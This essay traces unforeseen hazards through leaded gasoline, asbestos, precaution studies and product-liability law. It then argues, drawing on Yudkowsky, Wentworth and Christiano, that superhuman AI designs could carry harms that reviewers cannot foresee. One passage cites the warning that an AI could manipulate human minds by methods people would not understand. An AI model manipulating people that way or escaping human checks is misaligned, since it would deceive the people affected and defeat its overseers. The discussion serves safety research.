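The United States took lead out of gasoline partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which new cars had from the mid-1970s to clean their exhaust. Type Investigations' *The Secret History of Lead* (2000) reports that the country outlawed lead in automotive gasoline in 1986 and that average blood lead fell by more than 75 percent. It also cites a 1985 EPA estimate that lead-related heart disease had been killing as many as 5,000 Americans a year. The 1925 conference had not discussed heart disease as a danger of traffic fumes.

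Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small propeller airplanes still use it.

Estimates of the total harm are large and uncertain. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that leaded gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. A 2023 World Bank study by Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana covered lead from all sources worldwide, including paint, batteries and cookware. They estimated that in 2019 young children lost 765 million IQ points and 5.5 million adults died of heart disease because of lead. Their figure for deaths is several times higher than earlier estimates, mainly because they counted effects of lead on the heart other than raised blood pressure.

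Ignorance explains only part of this history. Researchers in 1925 already knew that lead was poisonous and that exhaust would spread it. They lacked the idea that it could injure a child who showed no sign of illness, but they had the beginnings of that idea by 1943. In 1966 the Surgeon General told the Senate that low levels might have subtle effects and that some studies had linked lead to intellectual disability in children. After that, weak regulation and an industry that had paid for most of the research contributed more to the delay than a missing concept did.

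### Asbestos dust and scarred lungs

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into thin, strong fibers. The fibers don't burn, and manufacturers could spin them into cloth, mix them into cement or wrap them around boilers. Handling asbestos releases fibers too fine to see, which people inhale deep into their lungs. The body's scavenger cells attack the fibers but can't digest them, which causes lasting inflammation and scarring. This scarring, called asbestosis, stiffens the lungs and makes the person short of breath.

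In her report for 1898, Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, included asbestos among four dusty trades that deserved attention. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen the "sharp, glass-like, jagged nature of the particles". Deane wrote that where the dust hung in the air in any quantity, the effects had proved injurious, as one might have expected.

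Montague Murray, a London doctor, treated a man who had worked in an asbestos factory for 14 years and said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. When the man died in 1900, Murray found asbestos fibers in his scarred lungs. Murray told a government committee about the case in 1906, but added that factories now controlled dust better and that the disease should become less common. The committee did not add the disease to the list of those that qualified for compensation. By 1918, according to a report by the insurance statistician Frederick Hoffman, American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers.

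The British government did not order a proper survey until 1928. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineer, published the results in 1930. Merewether examined 363 asbestos textile workers and found scarred lungs in 95 of them, or 26 percent. The disease was absent among people with less than about four years in the industry and affected most of those with 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because he examined only people who were still at work and so missed anyone who had died or become too ill to continue. Price described ways to enclose machines and extract the dust, and in 1931 Britain introduced dust regulations. They covered manufacturing but not the many people who later cut, sprayed or removed asbestos on building sites and in shipyards.

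### Cancers that took decades

The scarring was recognized much sooner than the cancers, mainly because heavy dust can scar the lungs within five to ten years, while lung cancer from asbestos usually takes 20 years or more to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin lining around the lungs or abdomen, often takes 30 to 50. The scarring also disabled people who worked in the same room, and the fibers in their lungs indicated the cause. The industry had employed few people before 1900, and many of those who breathed the most dust died of asbestosis or tuberculosis before they could develop cancer. As factories controlled their dust better, workers lived longer and more cancers appeared.

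Doctors also had trouble recognizing lung cancer as an effect of asbestos because the disease has other causes, and smoking was making it much more common in the same decades. American and British doctors independently described lung cancer in patients with asbestosis in 1935, but a few cases could easily have been coincidence. Merewether provided stronger evidence in his annual report for 1947. Of 235 people known to have died with asbestosis, 31 (13 percent) had lung cancer, compared with about 1 percent of people who had died with silicosis, a similar scarring caused by stone dust.

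Richard Doll, who had helped establish the link between smoking and lung cancer, showed in 1955 that asbestos work could also cause the disease. He studied 113 men who had spent at least 20 years in the dusty parts of a British asbestos factory and compared their deaths with national rates for men of the same ages. Those rates predicted 15.4 deaths, including 0.8 from lung cancer, but 39 of the men had died, 11 of them from lung cancer. All 11 also had asbestosis, so people could still hope that preventing this lung scarring would prevent the cancer. The sample was small, and Doll had no records of who smoked, but smoking could not plausibly have produced a lung cancer rate nearly 14 times the national one.

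By then the gap in knowledge was partly deliberate. In 1943 Leroy Gardner of the Saranac Laboratory in New York State had told the asbestos companies funding his research that nine of 11 mice that breathed the dust had developed lung tumors. He thought the experiment needed repeating with better controls, but he died before he could do it. When his colleagues published an account of the work in 1951, they left out the tumors because the companies insisted. The owners of the factory that Doll studied tried to stop him from publishing.

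Mesothelioma is different because doctors hardly knew of the disease. Many pathologists doubted that a tumor could begin in the lining of the lungs and assumed it had spread there from elsewhere. In the late 1950s a chest physician in Kimberley, South Africa, noticed that some patients with fluid around the lungs did not respond to treatment for tuberculosis, and that they tended to come from the direction of the blue-asbestos mines. The pathologist Christopher Wagner examined their tissue and presented the findings at a conference in 1959. In 1960 he, C. A. Sleggs and Paul Marchand published 33 cases of mesothelioma.

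All but one of the 33 patients had a probable link to the asbestos fields. Many had never worked in a mine. Some had lived nearby as children and played on the waste heaps, then moved away and fallen ill decades later. The paper had no comparison group, but one was hardly necessary for a tumor so rare that most doctors would never see a case. Rarity had also made it easier to recognize the cause of the limb defects from thalidomide. Doll's results had left open the hope that asbestos caused cancer only after exposures heavy enough to scar the lungs. The new cases overturned that hope, since people could evidently develop this cancer after slighter exposures.

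### Bans and deaths today

About 70 countries now ban asbestos, including Britain since 1999 and the whole European Union since 2005. The United States was much slower, partly because a court in 1991 struck down most of an earlier ban. In 2024 the EPA prohibited chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported, with phase-out periods of up to 12 years for some uses. The agency announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped the plan within weeks. Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine asbestos, and builders in much of Asia use asbestos cement.

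The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. The diseases develop so slowly that a ban takes decades to reduce deaths. Asbestos diseases still kill about 5,000 people a year in Britain, mostly because of dust they breathed before 1980.

### The four questions for each injury

| Harm and date | Endpoint known? | Pathway known? | Usable test? | Alarm raised? |
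|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers poisoned by tetraethyl lead, 1922–1924 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Kraus and others |
| Lead poisoning from exhaust, 1925 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it would have taken years | Yes, by Henderson, Hamilton and others |
| Lower intelligence in children who seem well, 1925 | Not as an effect of lead | No | Only in part: IQ tests existed, but measurements of small amounts of lead were unreliable | Only about vague ill health |
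| Asbestosis, 1898 | Yes, from other dusts | Yes | Yes, examining long-serving workers | Yes, by Deane |
| Lung cancer from asbestos, before 1935 | Yes | No | Possibly, long studies of animals or workers | No |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos, before 1959 | Barely | No | No | Only isolated case reports |

Early reviewers flagged both products. For ordinary lead poisoning and for asbestosis, all the answers were yes within a few years of the product's wide use or sooner, so people had clearly conceived of these hazards. The cancers fit the definition of an unconceived hazard much better, and mesothelioma fits it best. The loss of intelligence from lead is a borderline case. Edsall and Emerson had the general idea that lead might do more harm than doctors could see. A generous reader could count that as a warning, but no one could have designed Needleman's study from it.

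The unknown injuries also came from the same exposures as the known ones. The exhaust dust that might poison a traffic policeman also lowered children's IQ, and the asbestos fibers that scarred a weaver's lungs also caused tumors. Anyone who had acted fully on the warnings of 1898 or 1925 would have prevented most of the later harm without any concept of it. A CFC reviewer in 1930 had no such opportunity, because the gas posed no known danger that would have justified keeping it out of the air.

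## Whether anyone could have known: the historical record and the law

Manufacturers whose products turn out to be harmful often say that nobody could have known of the danger. This was true of CFCs for about forty years and of mesothelioma until the late 1950s, but not of ordinary lead poisoning or asbestosis. Four cases are too few to show how often the claim is true. Researchers have compiled larger collections of cases, but for other purposes, and courts have decided the question one product at a time.

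### Two collections of late lessons

The European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings* in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. For the first, outside experts wrote histories of 14 hazards. Each had to establish when the first credible scientific warning appeared, when the authorities acted and what the delay cost. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter, gives enough detail about the cases to sort them roughly:

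| How the harm came about | Cases in the 2001 volume |
|---|---|
| As a surprise | CFCs and related gases; DES; tributyltin (TBT), a paint ingredient that keeps barnacles off ships |
| Reviewers overlooked knowledge that others had | MTBE, a gasoline additive; growth hormones for livestock |
| People gave warnings, but the authorities acted late or not at all | Asbestos; benzene; PCBs, which were used in electrical equipment; radiation; antibiotics in livestock; sulfur dioxide; mad cow disease (BSE); overfishing; pollution of the Great Lakes |

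Some of these placements are debatable, but the differences between the groups are clear. Nobody had imagined that TBT would build up in animals at the top of the food chain. The specialists in engines and air pollution who reviewed MTBE disregarded available information about how long it lasts in groundwater and how bad it makes the water taste. In the 1960s, a British expert committee anticipated many of the later problems with drug resistance from livestock antibiotics, but researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s.

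The agency uses "institutional ignorance" for information that exists but does not reach the people making the decision, and "societal ignorance" for information that nobody has. A hazard nobody has conceived of can only involve societal ignorance, but the agency finds institutional ignorance in most of its cases. By the count above, three of the 14 hazards were surprises.

The 2013 volume contains even fewer clear surprises. It includes nine histories of health hazards, among them leaded gasoline, tobacco smoke, the pesticide DDT and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The European Environment Agency concludes that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier in these cases. Other chapters cover damage to ecosystems, such as the feminizing effect of the contraceptive pill on fish, or newer technologies whose risks were still in dispute, such as mobile phones.

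Counting by product makes unconceived hazards look rarer than they were, because one product can cause several injuries. Asbestos is counted as an ignored warning because of asbestosis, although nobody had thought of mesothelioma when those warnings began. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, which closes the second volume, calls this pattern "harm expansion". Researchers knew by the 1960s that PCBs interfered with eagles' reproduction, and later linked them to cancer and to neurological problems in children. Tobacco, lead and radiation have similar histories. Counting by injury would therefore find more unconceived hazards, many of them in products that people already had reason to distrust.

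A harm that no one could have foreseen may still have been avoidable for another reason. Trials in 1953 showed that DES did not prevent miscarriage in certain groups of women and did some harm. If doctors had acted on those results and stopped prescribing the drug, they would have spared many of their patients' daughters a cancer that no one yet suspected it could cause.

### Alarms that proved false

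Neither volume covers a fair sample of products. The editors looked for early warnings that people had failed to heed, so they were less likely to include a hazard that nobody had warned about. They also left out most products that worried people but turned out to be safe. While preparing the first volume, they asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

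The second volume tries to fill that gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as regulation of a risk that was not real. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 to 95 percent, that the risk did not exist. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies first, then those by national agencies, and then the scientific journals. The chapter's full list gives these totals:

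| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

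The 28 real risks include asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer, both of which critics had dismissed as scares in the 1990s.

One of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu resembling the 1918 strain, and one of them died. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and had vaccinated about 40 million people by the time it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The vaccination campaign led to some deaths. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder tumors in rats, apparently by a mechanism that does not operate in people. With thalidomide, tests on rats had the opposite flaw and failed to reveal a danger to people. The other two false alarms involved delays in allowing food irradiation and a 1971 decision to plant extra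 corn in case a crop disease returned.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but their figures are weak support for this. Their analysis repeats one that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox objected that the earlier analysis labels highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting risks this way is partly subjective and that other researchers might get different totals.

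Their definition also makes false alarms hard to find, since scientists can seldom show with high confidence that something is harmless. At the time of the chapter, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The definition also excludes scares that governments rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Among the cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms to the false ones raises the share to 15 of 43, or about a third. That is an upper limit for this group, because some of the unregulated alarms were justified, including the one over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

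Allan Mazur of Syracuse University started from a better list, which Edward Lawless had compiled in 1977, before the outcomes of many of the controversies were known. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book in the magazine *Resources*, Mazur checked 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 against later knowledge and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were more often right than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was right.

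If roughly four in ten public warnings were mistaken, officials who hesitated over a particular one were not necessarily foolish. But these lists cannot show how common unconceived hazards are, because every alarm, true or false, is about a hazard that somebody had thought of. The lists also omit the many products that nobody feared and that did no harm, as well as any product whose harm has yet to be noticed. A proper estimate would require choosing a sample of products on the day they went on sale and following them for decades. Without such a sample, the historical record shows at most that true surprises have happened repeatedly and make up a minority of the known disasters.

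### Clues that look obvious afterwards

Knowing the outcome of an event changes people's judgment of how foreseeable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not, and they were largely unaware that the information had influenced them.

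The damage CFCs do to the ozone layer also looks more predictable in hindsight than it was. By 1973 chemists had published everything needed to predict it, and a modern reader can set out the argument in four steps because they already know which four facts to pick. A reviewer with 1,000 published facts about a gas and the atmosphere could choose four of them in more than 41 billion ways, and nothing marked the right set as important. A good chemist would not combine facts at random, though, so the search was not necessarily hopeless. Schummer uses the case to argue that scientists have a moral duty to look for unknown hazards, which would make little sense if looking never worked.

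A fair test of the claim that "nobody could have known" has to set a date and use only documents from before it, such as Lovelock's 1973 remark that CFCs posed no conceivable hazard. It should also include warnings from the same period about harms that never occurred.

A lack of recorded warnings is harder to interpret. British officials reassured the public about BSE by pointing to a lack of evidence for certain dangers, although nobody was looking for that evidence. They assumed, for instance, that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. Scientists identified BSE in 1986 but did not start testing this assumption until 1989, and they eventually found that cows could pass it on. Companies may also have kept warnings out of the record, as asbestos firms did with the tumors in Leroy Gardner's mice. A lack of published warnings is good evidence of ignorance only if researchers were free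 to look for hazards and publish what they found.

### Stanford's argument from the history of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists are bad at thinking of all the serious possibilities, even in their own fields. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he observes that they often accept a theory by ruling out its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered the true theory.

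Stanford's historical examples include Charles Darwin, who proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Darwin did not seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. When his cousin Francis Galton suggested something similar, Darwin seems to have had trouble understanding it. Galton and the German biologist August Weismann also missed important alternatives. Stanford finds that scientists in many fields failed to think of a theory that later scientists accepted, though the evidence of the day supported it about as well as their own. He concludes that present-day scientists are probably in a similar position with their most fundamental theories.

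Older arguments of this type start from the fact that many successful theories turned out to be false. Critics can reply that today's theories are much better. Stanford's argument is about the theorists' imagination, and it is less obvious that this has improved.

The main objection is that scientists now search far more thoroughly, because there are more of them, with better instruments and faster ways to share results. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach has pointed out that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent. If the amount doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of all scientific work was done in the last 60 years. Most of the overturned theories date from before the bulk of this work was done, and many central theories have survived the much larger effort since. Stanford has replied that scientists may now do more research but explore a narrower range of ideas,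 because grant committees and peer reviewers prefer safe projects to radical ones.

The objection is weaker for hazards than for theories in one respect. Physicists and biologists study a world whose basic laws stay the same, so more research can gradually exhaust the possibilities. Safety reviewers keep getting new substances and machines, each of which may cause harm in a new way. Chemists could not have learned what CFCs do to the ozone layer by studying ammonia more carefully. Existing data also tend to contain results that a mistaken theory can't explain, but a product with a slow or distant effect may leave no such evidence until the damage is well advanced.

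Reviewers have an easier task than theorists in one respect, because they don't have to think of the correct pathway if an ordinary test will reveal the harm. The list of ways a body can visibly go wrong also grows much more slowly than the list of products. Better searching has therefore probably reduced the number of missed hazards that cause a familiar disease in the person exposed. It protects less well against effects that appear far away, decades later, or only in the average of a large population.

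We can also infer little about any one product from Stanford's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 new products has an independent 1 percent chance of carrying a serious hazard that nobody has thought of. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent, yet any particular product is 99 percent likely to be free of such a hazard. Regulators could therefore be almost certain that at least one product carries an unforeseen hazard and still have no reason to suspect one product more than another.

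### The European defense for undiscoverable defects

Courts have to reach a decision, because an injured person wants compensation from a particular company. Europe's first common rules on such compensation, Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985, owed much to the thalidomide disaster. They made manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they had not been careless. The injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

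Article 7(e) contained an exception, usually called the development-risk defense. A producer escaped liability by proving that, when the product went into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Supporters feared that companies would otherwise stop innovating or be unable to buy insurance. Opponents replied that the exception would leave the victims of another thalidomide without compensation. As a compromise, each country could drop the defense. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and Spain for food and medicines.

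Britain kept the development risks defence but worded it more generously than the European directive did. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer could avoid liability by showing that a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this excused any company that had done no worse than its competitors. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice ruled that the standard is the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of industry practice, and that producers are presumed to have it. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Britain won because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the Act differently from this standard.

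Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, explained accessibility with an example. An American researcher publishes a discovery in an English-language international journal, and a researcher in Manchuria publishes a similar one in a Chinese-language journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European company should know of the first but cannot be blamed for missing the second. Tesauro also thought that a single scientist's opinion could make a risk foreseeable, even if every other expert disagreed. By that standard, an unforeseeable risk is close to one that nobody has conceived of.

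The legal test is whether people could have discovered the defect, and a hazard may be discoverable from scattered findings before anyone has thought of it, as the threat from CFCs was in the early 1970s. The 1997 ruling does not settle how much a producer must do to combine published findings. The defense will almost never succeed if a company has to combine every accessible finding in every field, but it covers most unconceived hazards if the company only has to read what others have already concluded.

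The 2001 English case *A and Others v National Blood Authority* dealt with a danger that people knew about but could not yet detect in individual bags of blood. The 114 people who sued had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that an unidentified virus in donated blood was infecting perhaps 1 to 3 percent of transfusion patients. Scientists identified the virus only in the late 1980s, and British blood services did not begin routine screening until September 1991.

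The blood authorities argued that the defect in each bag was undiscoverable. Mr Justice Burton disagreed, ruling that the defense covers only risks whose existence is unknown. Once producers know, or should know, that some of their products are dangerous, they supply them at their own risk, even if no test can find the dangerous ones. The public was entitled to expect clean blood, and nobody had told patients otherwise. The decision is harsh on a service that could hardly stop giving transfusions, but it follows the distinction between being unaware of a hazard and knowing that it is possible.

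### Two answers from New Jersey

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers and their families claimed that asbestos companies had failed to warn them of the danger. The companies replied that no one had known of the danger to such workers at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defense and held that a company could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have discovered it.

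The court gave three reasons. First, manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, while a sick worker cannot. Second, liability encourages companies to invest in safety research, and what science knows at any time depends partly on how much they have invested. Third, a trial about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be expensive and would confuse the jury. The third reason is especially relevant to the historical cases because the court was in effect refusing to ask whether anyone could have known.

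Critics pointed out that no company can print a warning about a danger it has never thought of. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court largely retreated from *Beshada*, confining it to the circumstances of that case. Carol Feldman's teeth had turned gray after she took Declomycin, an antibiotic, as a small child in the early 1960s. The court held that a drug company must warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about from information that was reasonably available or obtainable. It held the company to the standard of an expert in its field and required it to prove that the information was unavailable.

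When a product causes harm through a hazard nobody had conceived of, *Beshada* makes the manufacturer pay, while *Feldman* leaves the cost with the injured person. *Beshada* may lead companies to do more research, but a rule like it could not have steered anyone away from CFCs in 1930, because chemists would still not have known which danger to look for.

### Software and AI under the new European rules

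The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products marketed from December 9, 2026. The adopted text said "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

European Union law now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. Information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book, though they do cover a digital file that directs a 3D printer or a machine tool. An AI system's written suggestion for a new material might therefore fall outside the rules as information, but a company that made and sold the material would be liable for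 it in the usual way.

The development-risk defense remains, and the explanatory text includes the 1997 court's standard. Under that standard, the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew. A country may keep an existing law that removes the defense. New exceptions to the defense must be limited to specific types of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate.

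The larger change for AI is that the defense no longer depends only on what was known when the product went into circulation. It also depends on what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can send out updates. If a company releases an AI system in 2027 and continues to update it, and researchers discover a defect in 2030, the company will therefore probably be unable to defend itself by showing that the defect was unknown in 2027. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the explanatory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

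It is unclear how this fits with the defense. Developers know that their systems sometimes behave in ways they did not predict, much as the blood authorities knew that some bags were infected. On Burton's reasoning, developers could not plead ignorance when a familiar kind of failure injured someone. But if merely knowing that something might go wrong counted as knowing the risk, nobody could ever use the defense, because every sensible manufacturer has a catch-all category for unforeseen problems. Courts will have to decide how specific the knowledge must be.

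Claimants also get help with proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. A person suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works internally to obtain this presumption, though the company may rebut it.

The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They do not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss on their own, nor damage to something no individual owns, such as the ozone layer. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. The new directive extends this limit to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, which would help many people with delayed illnesses but would still be too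 short for most cases of mesothelioma.

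## The argument that superhuman AI output could carry such harms

The people who reviewed CFCs around 1930 knew about as much chemistry as the people who made them. Anyone who reviews a design by a highly capable AI system may be worse off, because the design could depend on knowledge that only the system has. Some researchers expect this to make unforeseen harm more likely. One can put their reasoning as four premises:

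1. Superhuman output works through facts that its evaluators do not know.
2. Some of its side effects also run through such facts.
3. Evaluators can flag only harms they can formulate.
4. Some of these harms are serious and show no sign during review.

If all four are true, serious harms can pass review without looking like failures.

Suppose an AI system proposes an additive that doubles the life of car batteries through a chemical effect that no one has described. When people scrap the batteries, traces of the additive get into groundwater, where the same effect slowly weakens concrete. Reviewers test the additive for fire, poisoning and cancer and find nothing wrong. None of them thinks to test it on concrete, and foundations would not begin to crack for 30 years.

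The conclusion is only that such harms can get through. How often they would do so depends on how often each premise holds, and the argument includes no figures for that.

### Yudkowsky's points about checking

Much of this reasoning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Points 28 to 30 are about checking such a system's output.

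Point 28 is that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they don't, so they cannot foresee all of its options or all the consequences of its output. Point 29 is that the effects of an output depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. Nobody can therefore tell by inspecting the output whether its effects will be good.

Point 30 concerns plans drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People cannot carry out such a plan today, so the AI would have to know something they don't, if only that a certain series of steps leads to the desired result. People could not work out from their own knowledge everything else those steps would do. Yudkowsky thinks that if people could fully understand an AI's plans in some domain in advance, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that domain.

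In point 36, Yudkowsky warns that an AI could manipulate human minds by methods that people would not understand even if they saw them. He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not have understood why it would produce cold air, because the machine relies on laws of physics they didn't know. The example also illustrates premise 1 well.

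The history of real air conditioners complicates the argument, though. Engineers in the 1930s knew why a machine filled with CFC-12 cooled the air, but they did not know that the fluid would damage the ozone layer. People can understand how a product works and still miss its worst side effect, so premise 2 can be true even where premise 1 is false. Reviewers can already miss harms from designs they understand, and a design that relies on unknown facts adds to that problem.

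### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the danger. Nobody can take back the plans once they spread, so before long anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear weapon.

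This hazard falls outside the definition of "unconceived" used here, because everyone has the concept of a bomb and physicists have known since the 1950s that fusion can power one. The inventor could also have tested for the hazard by asking the model a single question, and so resembles a company that skips an available test. A short checklist would have prevented the disaster. OpenAI already checks whether its models could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

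Wentworth's general point is harder to answer with a checklist. He argues that people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, and that those are the problems whose dangers they are least likely to recognize. He concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. If the generator's plans had led to crumbling concrete instead of bombs, no sensible list of questions would have covered that danger. The inventor could have asked "What might go wrong?", but this would have helped only if the model could identify the problem with the concrete and included it in its answer.

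One commenter on the scenario reads it as a story about dangerous technology becoming widely available, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted. On that reading, the remedy is to control who can use the model and for what. Another commenter describes how a model could inherit other people's oversights. Suppose that 99 percent of the people who invent a simple fusion generator notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1 percent miss it and publish. A model that imitates published writing would then describe the generator without mentioning the danger. This applies most directly to a model trained only to predict text, but it is a plausible way for an AI system to learn a design without the warning that should go with it.

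### How much AI systems will know that people do not

Yudkowsky notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. This supports premise 1 in one domain but is no evidence for premise 2. Unlike a new chemical, which may have many side effects, even a brilliant Go move has none outside the game, because the rules specify everything a move can do.

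Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop training from human feedback, doubts that early powerful AI systems will know much that people don't. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests that they may understand roughly the same things as people but slightly better, or understand less but work much faster and more cheaply. Their scientific knowledge may come mostly from reasoning and experiments that human scientists would recognize. He expects them to transform the world well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of it.

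This objection has some force, because output can be superhuman without being hard to understand. A million-line program written in a week would be superhuman even if every line were ordinary. Premise 1 is false for that program, and its reviewers would need time more than new concepts.

But Christiano also accepts that premise 1 may become true. In a list of difficulties his organization has studied, he notes that AI training might be a much more efficient way to learn about the world than human-style science, even automated science. AI systems might then inevitably understand things that people do not. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how soon this will happen and how far it will go.

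The volume of work may overwhelm reviewers long before its content exceeds their knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues examined the public code repositories of 224 organizations involved in AI. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Reviewers were therefore writing roughly the same number of comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. The figures cover somewhat different groups of programmers, and fewer comments per line may partly reflect cleaner code, but the drop is large enough to suggest that people are reading less carefully.

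Heavy workloads leave reviewers little time or attention to think of new hazards. A chemist with 50 proposals to approve by the end of the day is unlikely to wonder what a battery additive does to concrete. Heavy workloads can also let a flaw through because nobody read the code, but that flaw is not an unconceived hazard.

### Familiar injuries from unfamiliar causes

Known science limits the side effects a design can have, and one might object to premise 2 on those grounds. For example, chemists can be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the designer. But these limits still allow an enormous number of effects that nobody has considered. The reactions that destroy ozone were consistent with the laws chemists knew in 1930. Harmful side effects can also come from new combinations of familiar facts, like the ones Molina and Rowland put together.

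Premise 3 has a more serious weakness, which is that it is false as stated. People recognize death, illness and loss whatever the cause, so they can detect some harms without having thought of how the product would cause them. If the battery additive made factory workers collapse, managers could stop production without understanding its chemistry.

However, reviewers can take warning from a familiar injury only if it appears where and when they are looking. Rats in a refrigerant laboratory in 1930 would not have developed skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer, because the ozone layer was still intact. The harm from DES appeared too late for reviewers to see, and the harm from low levels of lead was too small to notice in any one child.

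A more accurate version of premise 3 is that evaluators can flag a harm only if they can formulate it or if it affects something they are already measuring. With this change, the argument covers far fewer harms. It no longer applies to a drug that quickly makes patients ill or a program that visibly corrupts its users' files, but it still applies to harms that are delayed, distant or spread thinly over a large population.

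### Whether checking is easier than making

A common reason for optimism is that people can often judge work they could not have done themselves. Someone who cannot design a computer chip can still run programs on one and see how fast it is. Christiano considers Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check an AI's most important plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". If that holds for safety too, people could supervise AI systems considerably more capable than themselves.

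Wentworth thinks this belief explains most of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that Christiano holds a stronger view than the familiar slogan, namely that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth believes the opposite, and cites the things in his house as evidence. If he thoroughly researched one at random, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or the refrigerator, he would expect to find faults that he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI systems to get similarly flawed work, because they won't know what to look for.

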